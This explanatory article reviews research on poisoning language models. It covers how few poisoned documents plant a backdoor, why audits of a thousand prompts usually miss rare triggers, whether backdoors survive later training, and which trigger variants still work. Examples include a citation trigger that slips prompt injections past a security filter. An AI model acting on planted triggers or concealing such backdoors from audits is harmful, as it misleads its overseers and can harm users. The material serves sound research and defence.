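# When poisoned training data stays dormant: the gap between poisoned samples and deployment queries

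## Poisoned samples, later queries and what "dormant" means

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model in which someone plants training examples that change what the model later does or says. For a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one token (a small piece of text) after another, those examples are pieces of text. The attacker cannot control what users will type months later, once the model is part of a product. A planted effect can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, and it can also appear in answers where the attacker never intended it. When the effect appears depends largely on how the planted text relates to what users ask.

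Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it better predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. Much of this text comes from the public web, including personal sites and blogs, so anyone can publish something that ends up in a training set, as Anthropic points out. After pretraining, the model can continue documents but is not much good at answering questions. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples that the developer picks for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are conversations, and training on them turns the model into an assistant. Developers format these conversations with a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's, and the finished product formats every query with the same template.

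A poisoned sample is a single training example planted at either stage of training. Poisoned samples can be a tiny part of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a working attack that used 250 documents.

Poisoned samples may teach a model a backdoor, a learned rule that produces the planted behaviour when some condition holds and ordinary behaviour otherwise. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trains a model to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar puts a short odd phrase before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, if someone asks for the capital of Peru and adds "I think the answer is Quito", the model answers Lima, but it answers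 Quito if the phrase comes before the question. The phrase is the trigger, the feature of an input that activates the backdoor. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, and they distinguish fixed insertions like this phrase from triggers that are properties of the text, such as its syntax, its style or a concept it mentions. A date or a format can also be a trigger.

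The samples may also teach an injected fact, a false claim that the model learns from training text without any intended trigger, such as a secret phrase. For example, if a model is trained on many statements that Berlin is the capital of France, any question that involves the French capital could produce the error, though it often doesn't.

### Two distributions and one function

The attacker chooses the poisoned samples, which come from a distribution we can call *P*. The deployment queries, the inputs the model receives once it is in use, come from another distribution, *Q*, which the users determine. Distribution shift usually means a difference between the training data as a whole and the inputs the model receives later. Here it means only the difference between the poisoned samples and the queries, so *P* and *Q* can be far apart even when the rest of the training data looks just like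 what users type.

For each input *x*, *a*(*x*) is the chance that the planted effect appears when the model receives that input. The same question can get different answers on different tries because assistants usually draw their words at random from the probabilities they compute. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls *a*(*x*) the elicitation probability. It can be measured directly by running the same query many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. This takes a lot of computation, so most of the paper's experiments instead use the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful output, or to a telling keyword in it.

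Training on the poisoned samples raises *a*(*x*) for inputs that are likely under *P*. For other inputs, *a*(*x*) depends on how the model generalises, which nobody sets directly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured a gradual change between triggered and normal behaviour, although they define a backdoored model as following one policy if the trigger is in the input and another if it isn't. They tested models that had a five-token trigger on random fragments of it. In a very small Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor roughly half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model responded at high rates to fragments of three tokens or more, while the Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments.

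The surfacing rate *S* is the average height of the map, weighted by where the queries fall:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[a(x)]$$

Suppose *a*(*x*) is high inside some active region *R* and practically zero outside it. Then *S* is the share of queries that fall in *R* multiplied by the average activation there. *S* can be small because few queries from *Q* fall in *R*, or because *a*(*x*) is low even for relevant queries.

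Suppose a backdoor fires 95% of the time on a phrase that occurs in 1 query in 10,000, and a false fact appears in 0.95% of answers on a subject that makes up 1 query in 100. Both have a surfacing rate of 0.0095%, so a user could not tell them apart by frequency. An auditor could, because a thousand questions on the false fact's subject should produce the falsehood nine or ten times, while a thousand questions on any subject will most likely produce nothing from the backdoor if none of them contains the phrase.

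Note that *S* belongs to a model and a *Q* together. The same weights can have a negligible surfacing rate among schoolchildren and a high one among tax lawyers. The attacker, who knows the trigger, can type it and so work with a private *Q* that lies entirely inside *R*. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, build this into their formal definition. Write *f* for the original function, *f*\* for the backdoored one and *x*\* for the trigger input. The backdoor counts as valid if

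$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The two functions disagree on at most a small share ε of inputs from some distribution *D*, and the trigger is an input on which they disagree. Disagreement is guaranteed to be rare only under *D*. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the same point about bad outputs in general: inputs that were very rare can become common after the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift.

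### What 1,000 test prompts can find

Say that 1 prompt in 10,000 falls in the active region and that activation there is 95%, as with the backdoor above. An auditor who knows nothing of the trigger draws *n* prompts from *Q* and runs each once. Each prompt has a chance of 0.0001 × 0.95 = 0.000095 of showing the effect, so the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1 - 0.000095)^n$$

This comes to about 9% with 1,000 prompts and about 94% with 30,000. Even a respectable audit of 1,000 prompts will therefore usually miss the backdoor. An audit of 30,000 will usually trigger it, though someone still has to notice the strange answer among the transcripts.

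A clean result puts only a loose upper limit on how often incidents occur. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event fails to occur in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 3/*n*. For 1,000 prompts the limit is 0.3%, some thirty times the actual rate in the example. The clean audit is therefore compatible with 3,000 incidents a day at a service that handles a million queries daily, although the actual rate would produce about 95.

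Jones and colleagues describe this mismatch of scale as a general weakness of testing before release. Evaluation sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. Wu and Hilton note that when an event's probability is far below 1/*n*, *n* random samples almost always produce zero hits, so the count can't be used to tell a rate of one in ten billion from one many orders of magnitude smaller. To get reliable reference values for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, they ran models of at most four layers on more than four billion random inputs per setting, which nobody does with a commercial assistant.

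The 9% and the 94% both assume that the prompts are independent draws from *Q*. Real test sets often break this assumption. If the 1,000 prompts are 50 questions in 20 paraphrases each, and all paraphrases of a question fall on the same side of the region's border, the audit has only 50 independent chances to hit the region. The probability of any hit then drops from 9% to about 0.5%, although the expected number of hits stays the same because hits come in groups of 20. Prompts from an old benchmark may not come from anything like *Q*, in which case the calculation doesn't apply.

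Jones and colleagues use a small test set to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment. They estimate the elicitation probability of each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assume that test and deployment queries share one distribution, and that the highest values increase towards the extreme in a regular way. A backdoor triggered by an exact phrase is probably about the worst case for this method. A prompt without the phrase has an *a*(*x*) near zero however close its subject is, so if the test set doesn't include the phrase, its top ten values give no evidence that the phrase exists.

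### How experimenters score a backdoor

None of the metrics that Fendley and colleagues define in their review accounts for how often users will supply the trigger. Experimenters know the trigger, so they score test inputs that contain it separately from those that don't.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the surfacing rate on inputs that contain the trigger. Clean accuracy (CA) is how often the model behaves normally on inputs without it. Souly and colleagues use both for a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. There, ASR is the share of triggered generations that switch, and CA is the share of untriggered generations that don't. They add near-trigger accuracy (NTA), which is how often the model behaves normally on inputs that contain something similar to the trigger but distinct from it. NTA measures how precise the backdoor is, or how steeply the surfacing rate drops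 at the edge of the region on the map.

These scores connect to the surfacing rate once one knows τ, the share of deployment queries that contain the trigger:

$$S = \tau \cdot \mathrm{ASR} + (1 - \tau)(1 - \mathrm{CA})$$

The second term is easy to overlook, but it can be larger than the first. If τ stays at 1 in 10,000 and the ASR at 95%, but clean accuracy is 99.9% instead of perfect, the leak on ordinary queries contributes about ten times as much to *S* as the trigger does. The auditor's chance of a hit in 1,000 prompts then rises from 9% to about two in three. A leak of this size would occur if near-trigger accuracy were 90% and phrases similar to the trigger made up 1% of all queries. A backdoor needs both precision and a rare trigger to stay hidden, and a high ASR is not evidence that it has either.

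Clean accuracy has a second meaning in the literature, which is easy to confuse with the first. Khilar uses the term for the fraction of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which is about 0.88 with or without the backdoor. The other 12% are presumably mostly ordinary mistakes, so this number does not belong in the formula. An owner would notice a drop in this accuracy, so it matters that poisoning did not cause one.

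An injected fact has no trigger, so there is no set of triggered queries to score. The usual test is a direct probe, a question about the fact itself, such as "What is the capital of France?" A wrong answer alone does not show that the false text caused it, because small models get capitals wrong anyway and further training of any kind can damage what a model already knew. The test therefore needs a matched control, a model trained in the same way on truthful versions of the same text. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) kept the number of training rows, their order, the sentence templates, the schedule and the random seed identical across each pair of models, and changed only whether the planted statements named the true capital or a false one. The effect of the falsehood is then the difference between the two models' surfacing rates.

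### Three ways to be dormant

A planted effect is dormant when it is present in the model but does not visibly change the model's responses to the queries people are sending it. This can happen in three ways, and a test that detects one may not detect another.

In the simplest case, the relevant query never comes. Khilar's model would keep answering "Lima" indefinitely among users who have no reason to type the odd phrase. In the formula, *Q* gives the active region almost no weight. This dormancy can end without any change to the model if people start asking different things. An auditor can only try more queries, try more varied ones, or look for the trigger by some means other than querying the model.

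A planted fact can also go unused when a relevant query arrives. For example, a model might name Berlin when asked for the capital of France, yet address a letter to the French government to Paris because it doesn't use the planted fact to work out the address. Tian and Rizoiu found a wide gap of this sort in a guessing game, where models that favoured the wrong capital on nearly every direct question acted on it in only a minority of decisions. In such cases, direct questions overstate the practical damage, so measuring how often the falsehood surfaces in letters or briefings requires testing the model on those tasks.

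The remaining possibility is harder to detect because the model still answers the direct probe correctly. Training has shifted the model's preference towards the false answer, but not enough to make that answer the most probable. Suppose that before the poisoning a model gave Paris a probability of 90% and Berlin practically none, and that afterwards it gives Paris 48% and Berlin 45%. If the system always outputs the most probable answer, it still replies "Paris", and *a*(*x*) for that question is exactly zero. If it instead samples its answers from the same probabilities, as most chat products do, Berlin appears in 45% of replies. The same weights can therefore be dormant or not depending on how the system chooses its answers. Rewording the question slightly, or adding a little more false text in a later round of training, could also make Berlin the most probable answer. Tian and Rizoiu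 saw near-ties like this in small models that still ranked the true capital first, and some of those models' decisions had already shifted to the false one. Because the answers themselves look the same, an auditor has to compare the probabilities of the two answers with those in a matched control to detect the change.

Some planted effects stay dormant until a later change to the model rather than a later query, which is a separate issue. For example, the backdoors in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model, and those in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) appear when a user compresses the model's weights to a lower precision.

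## A backdoor learned from 250 documents

A backdoor that depends on one exact string is about the simplest effect an attacker can plant, and its active region should have a sharp edge. Souly and colleagues tested whether a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to create such a region during pretraining. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained saw about 260 billion tokens, so 0.1% would be roughly 155,000 documents of the length they used.

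The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A model that learns this pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

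Gibberish is a convenient behaviour to plant because it is measurable in a model that cannot yet follow instructions. The measure is perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as if each token were a blind pick from 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 held-out pieces of text, with and without the trigger at the end, and subtracted one perplexity from the other. A model that simply writes badly scores high on both, so the difference isolates the trigger's effect. They found that an increase above 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

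The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one, yet the effect was similar despite this roughly 22-fold difference. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, most consistently in the runs with 500 documents.

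### Both sides of the boundary

Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, the switch from English to German, to measure how often the trigger works and whether a similar string would work too. An average rise in perplexity doesn't measure either of these. They planted the backdoor in Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout its training, so others can resume training from any of them.

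Clean accuracy did not change, but near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat. When the researchers continued training on clean text, near-trigger accuracy quickly returned to almost 100%, while the attack success rate fell only slowly. Clean training therefore weakens the backdoor, but it also leaves an auditor with fewer accidental activations that could reveal it.

The fine-tuning experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally refuses harmful requests. The backdoor was meant to make it comply when a request contained the trigger. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests. Its clean accuracy was 100% and its near-trigger accuracy was 93%, meaning it also complied with about 7% of harmful requests that contained a string similar to the trigger.

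Ordinary benchmarks would not have shown that this model was poisoned. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned on the same number of examples without any poison scored 50%. The fine-tuning data lowered performance even without poison, and the poisoned mixture happened to lower it less.

The model stayed normal without the trigger largely because its training data also included examples of normal behavior without the trigger. For every triggered harmful request with a compliant answer, Souly and colleagues included an untriggered harmful request with a refusal. Without those refusals, a model could fit the poisoned samples equally well by complying with all harmful requests. To fit both kinds of example, it has to make its response depend on the trigger. Pretraining doesn't require adding such examples, because nearly all of the corpus is already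 text without the trigger that continues normally.

Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of the two kinds of harmful request, so they did not test what happens when the refusals are scarce. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied this balance across 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall*. Their backdoor makes an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, take an extra harmful action when a trigger is present. They counted the backdoor as learned if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. When there were at least as many benign examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor fired it on no more than 2% of untriggered requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones, only 7 of 27 did. The benign data didn't stop the models from learning the harmful action, but it usually confined the action to triggered requests.

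### Why the number matters more than the share

Souly and colleagues tested in several other ways whether the attack's success depends on the absolute number of poisoned samples. On Pythia, they varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the success rate followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. They also started poisoning Pythia at three points in its original training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text, and the attack needed about the same number of poisoned batches each time. In the Llama experiments, increasing the fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

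For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they fine-tuned through the company's public interface, they fitted a formula for the attack success rate, with β poisoned samples in a dataset of *n* examples:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

To hold the success rate constant as *n* grows, 0.9^β × ln(*n*/2) has to stay the same. If the amount of data grows a hundredfold, from *n* = 1,000 to 100,000, ln(*n*/2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8, a factor of 1.74, and the attacker needs about five more poisoned samples to offset that. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation, so the five is only a rough illustration of how weakly the number of poisoned samples needed depends on the amount of data.

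A likely explanation is that a language model learns what follows a given context, not an average over everything it has read. Clean documents practically never contain the trigger, so poisoned documents make up nearly all the training texts that do, however large the corpus is. Another billion clean tokens would add practically no examples of the trigger followed by normal text, so they should do little to undo the association. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This would fit their observation that the model needed more poisoned samples when they packed many into each batch, and so into fewer updates.

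This makes it less likely that a large enough clean corpus would dilute a backdoor away. If anything, a larger corpus helps the attacker, who has more places to plant text but doesn't need to plant more of it.

The number of poisoned examples required generally doesn't depend on the amount of clean data, but it varies a lot between behaviours and training set-ups. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, no model trained on fewer than about 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss (the error that training minimises), but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. One exception to the constant number comes from preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke,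 Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a general-purpose backdoor failed if less than about 5% of such data was poisoned.

In their own experiments, Clarke and colleagues show that adding clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned samples alone do not. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contain no German, but another copy of the model can pick up traits from such data. A copy trained on only these 5,000 poisoned lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect, so longer training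 does not explain the result.

In the poisoned lists, the name and the task of continuing numbers always occur together. Training can attribute the German to either, and it favours the task, which is the more prominent feature. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share *L* of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

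$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

*n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the match with the measured 72% isn't evidence for the model. Its prediction for unrelated clean data is more informative. With *q* = 0, *L* stays at 3% however much clean data there is. Consistent with this, the German answers disappeared when Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

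In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues increased the number of harmless instructions a hundredfold, but these have little to do with the boundary between triggered and untriggered harmful requests. Refusals mark that boundary, and they always matched the poisoned samples in number. The result therefore does not show that clean data in general is unimportant.

### What later training removes

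Clean data affects a backdoor differently when it comes after the poisoned data than when it is mixed in. Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor weakened at different rates. Three versions with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data all started close to 100% attack success. One version's success rate fell faster than another's at first, but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. A high success rate right after poisoning is evidently a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusions about the cause. In the Llama experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced attack success to nearly zero.

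Souly and colleagues also ran a small simulation of alignment training, with German standing in for malicious behaviour. They fine-tuned poisoned models on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples reduced attack success in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the simulation reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. But this training directly opposes the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't target it this way. They say they did not assess whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into a product.

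Several groups tested in 2026 whether backdoors survive later training, with mixed results. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during SFT that made models comply with harmful requests, then trained the models on clean preference data. Attack success fell to near zero in every model they tried, but they describe the backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated. In one of their pipelines, poisoned preference data had no meaningful effect on a model with clean SFT, but it brought the backdoor out in a model with poisoned SFT. Some effect of the earlier poisoning must have remained in the weights, although a test with the exact trigger would have found almost nothing.

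*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor in a model that a developer obtains from someone else and trains further as a programming agent. The attack success rate started at 100%. After SFT on benign tasks, it fell to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, with ups and downs along the way. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks, then left these rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

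Both of those backdoors came from fine-tuning. In the closest follow-up to the pretraining experiments, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a corpus with 0.1% poison. They then turned the models into command-line agents with clean SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when a prompt contained the trigger. They ran the agent 32 times on each triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful if the command appeared at least once. Against the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was one that can occur in ordinary requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. With a less effective kind of poisoned document, these rates were 3.2% and 0.0%. None of the agents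 issued the command on a benchmark of ordinary requests without the trigger.

Running each prompt 32 times and counting any success makes a backdoor look stronger than it is on a single query. For the rare string, the command appeared in only 1.8% of individual runs, but 10.5% of prompts produced it at least once in 32 tries. If every triggered prompt had a 1.8% chance per run, about 44% of prompts would have produced it at least once. The activations must therefore cluster on a minority of prompts, where the command appeared in roughly one run out of six. Even with the trigger present, the rest of the prompt strongly affects whether the backdoor activates.

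Clean SFT made this backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the rare string worked on 0.4% of prompts right after pretraining and on 13.1% after SFT. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial figure to the chat template, which the pretrained model had not yet learned. Anyone who tested the model for this command before SFT would have badly underestimated how often it would work afterward.

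Larger models were more vulnerable in these experiments. With the more common trigger, the attack's success rate was 13.1% in the smallest agent and 51.9% and 92.7% in the two larger ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference between named entities. In that study, SFT left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the range of model sizes and the fine-tuning, so it's hard to say which trend would hold for a much larger commercial model.

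The two studies also used very different amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, ten times the 250 in Souly and colleagues' main result, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. That figure comes from a single training run. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

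## A citation as trigger: which similar inputs also work

Near-trigger accuracy measures how often a backdoor stays inactive on strings similar to its trigger, but not which kinds of similarity matter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examines which kinds do for a backdoor in a small security filter. The filter is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, plus an adapter, a file of weight changes that users download and add to the model. It labels each prompt as benign or as an injection, an attempt to slip unauthorized instructions into an application built on a language model. The trigger is a technical citation placed before the prompt, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". RFCs (Requests for Comments) are numbered documents that specify how the internet works. Each poisoned sample is an injection that starts with this citation and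 is labeled "benign", so someone who knows the citation can get injections past the filter.

Lelle added up to 50 poisoned samples to 546 clean ones and tested each adapter on 60 new injections. With 10 poisoned samples or fewer, the citation had almost no effect. With 15 it got about 31% of injections past the filter, and with 25 it got all of them past. Accuracy on prompts without the citation stayed at about 95% throughout, so a standard test would have shown nothing unusual. Results varied a lot between 15 and 25 poisoned samples. With 22, attack success averaged 69% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes the variation to which injections were chosen for poisoning. However, the random seed that determined this choice also set the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

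### A map of what activates the filter's backdoor

Lelle put 42 prefixes, in ten categories, in front of the test injections. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned samples, citations of other RFCs with a section number succeeded 96% of the time. Similarly structured citations of other bodies' standards, such as "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", succeeded 17% of the time. RFC citations without a section number succeeded 90% of the time, and section numbers without an RFC succeeded 5% of the time. Writing the original citation in capitals or leaving out a space made no difference.

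The adapter had therefore learned something like "RFC followed by a number". This is broader than the exact string but narrower than the general idea of a technical citation, which Lelle had expected it to learn.

The 17% for other bodies is well above the 3% for random rare phrases, and an unpoisoned adapter let through almost none of these injections. The 17% is an average over several citations. In a smaller set of 15 prefixes without any RFC, the most effective one worked on about 35% of injections. Some changes to the trigger make it fail fairly abruptly, while others weaken it gradually.

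With fewer poisoned samples, other RFCs lagged further behind the trained one. Their success rate was 26% against 53% with 20 poisoned samples, and 92% against 100% with 25. Lelle suggests that the model first more or less memorises the string and later reorganises what it has learned around the RFC token. A simpler explanation is also possible. The filter always outputs its more probable label, so a prefix works only if it shifts the probabilities enough to change which label that is. Suppose other RFCs always produce 80% of the trained citation's shift. They would lag far behind while that shift is small, and catch up once 80% of it is enough to change the label on most inputs. The success rates fit both explanations, and deciding between them would require the probabilities.

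### The same samples can teach a different rule

When Lelle trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with 25 poisoned samples, the model learned a different rule. The trained citation worked on most injections in two of three runs, but other RFC citations worked on only 21% and 26%. Success depended on whether the prefix began with "per". Prefixes beginning with "per" worked 84% and 90% of the time in those two runs, compared with 6% and 10% for all others. Lelle's summary rounds these rates to 0.90 and 0.05.

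Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a control, worked on 85% and 90% of injections. Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, and the first piece is the same "per" token that opens the citation. The original citation in capital letters worked on only 5% and 8%. Lelle did not test "Per", which is how people would usually write it at the start of a sentence.

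The poisoned samples do not determine which of these rules a model learns, because "per", "RFC" and the number always appeared together, as the name and the task did in Clarke and colleagues' number lists. All three Llama runs favoured "per", including the one with a weak backdoor, so which rule a model learns seems to depend more on the base model than on chance. Lelle cannot yet explain this, but possible factors are how each model splits text into tokens, how common those tokens were in pretraining, and whether a model gives more weight to early words or to informative ones.

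The wording of the trigger matters too. Lelle trained the original Qwen model on a longer phrase, made mostly of common words, that claims an administrator's authorization. The phrase worked on 79% of injections on average. In one run, changing a verb or the code at the end reduced its success rate only from 82% to 78%, but using capital letters reduced it to 42%. The phrase did not transfer to any other category. It contains no single rare word, so the model may have had to learn a combination of words, though Lelle did not test this.

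The table compares the three backdoors, each trained with 25 poisoned samples. The ranges cover the two successful Llama runs and all three runs with the authorization phrase.

| Prefix before the injection | Qwen, RFC citation | Llama, RFC citation | Qwen, authorization phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | 100% | 90–97% | 72–90% |
| Trained trigger, slightly altered | 98% | 69–74% | 58–70% |
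| Other RFC with section | 92% | 21–26% | 1–3% |
| Other technical body with section | 20% | 43–48% | 0–2% |
| Legal or regulatory citation | 3% | 45–48% | 0–2% |
| Section number alone | 3% | 23–27% | 0% |
| Random rare phrase | 3% | 19–22% | 1–2% |

The middling Llama figures average over prefixes that worked at very different rates. Of the four citations of other technical bodies with a section number, the two that begin with "per" usually worked and the other two rarely did, so the average is around 45%. An auditor who tried only the two without "per" would have concluded that such citations hardly work.

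### Parts, order and position

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained models to misclassify texts, such as film reviews, that contained the name "James Bond", then tested the full name and each word alone. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 87% of texts containing the full name, 43% with only "James" and 41% with only "Bond". The model gets about 20% of such texts wrong without any trigger, so the full name adds 67 percentage points and each word alone adds a little over 20, or about a third as much.

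Reversing the name to "Bond James" reduced the success rate considerably. Replacing one word with a similar one, as in "Jim Bond" or "James Bind", also weakened the trigger but left a noticeable effect. The success rate was 74% with one extra word between "James" and "Bond", 50% with two, and 44% with twenty, which is about the same as for "James" alone.

When Sivapiromrat and colleagues put several similar triggers in the poisoned samples, a wider range of inputs worked. "James" alone worked 71% of the time, and the full name worked 86% of the time even with twenty words between "James" and "Bond". More poison alone does not explain this, because the same two rates were only 43% and 46% when the added triggers were less similar to "James Bond".

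Order mattered even more in *BadEngram* (2026), which describes a backdoor in a memory component that responds to sequences of tokens. The exact trigger worked 97% of the time, and its first five tokens worked 80% of the time. Reversing or shuffling the trigger's tokens cut the success rate to about 0.1%. Moving the intact trigger to a different position hardly changed the result.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, also tested the trigger's position, with three kinds of backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter models. They conclude that a trigger's position and exact form make little difference, and they found that altered versions of the trigger words could elicit harmful answers too. But in their own results, one backdoor in Llama 2 worked on 33 of 50 harmful requests with the trigger at the start and on only 9 with it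 at the end. Small differences mean little with just 50 requests per test, but this one is too large to dismiss as noise.

### The trigger generalization gap

A single number can summarise how much a backdoor loses when the trigger changes. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, define the trigger generalization gap (TGG) in a study of image classifiers, where a trigger is a faint pattern added to a picture:

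$$\mathrm{TGG} = \max(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{trained}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unseen}})$$

The first rate is how often the attack succeeds with the trigger from the poisoned samples. The second is the average success rate over a chosen set of triggers that did not appear in training. If the unseen triggers succeed more often on average than the trained one, the gap is zero.

The gap depends on which unseen triggers the tester chooses. For Lelle's adapter with 50 poisoned samples, it is 4 percentage points when the unseen triggers are other RFCs with section numbers, and 83 when they are equivalent citations from other bodies. Near-trigger accuracy has the same limitation, because someone has to decide which strings count as similar.

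Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which an unseen trigger is sure to work. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, uses it to calculate a score for every class, and picks the class with the highest score. Images with the trained trigger have representations scattered around a centre. Suppose that at this centre the attacker's class leads the runner-up by a margin *m*, and that no score changes by more than *L* per unit of distance nearby. Moving a distance *s* from the centre lowers the attacker's score by at most *Ls* and raises a rival's by at most *Ls*, so the lead shrinks by at most 2*Ls*. An unseen trigger therefore works if it puts the image's representation less than *m*/(2*L*) from the centre.

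Images with an unseen trigger have their own centre, at a distance *d* from the first. Let *r* be a radius around it that contains, say, 95% of them. The unseen trigger then works on at least 95% of images if

$$d + r < \frac{m}{2L}$$

For example, if *m* = 6 and *L* = 1, the safe distance is 3. A trigger with *d* = 1.5 and *r* = 1 meets the condition because *d* + *r* is 2.5. A trigger with *d* = 2.5 and the same *r* fails the condition but may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

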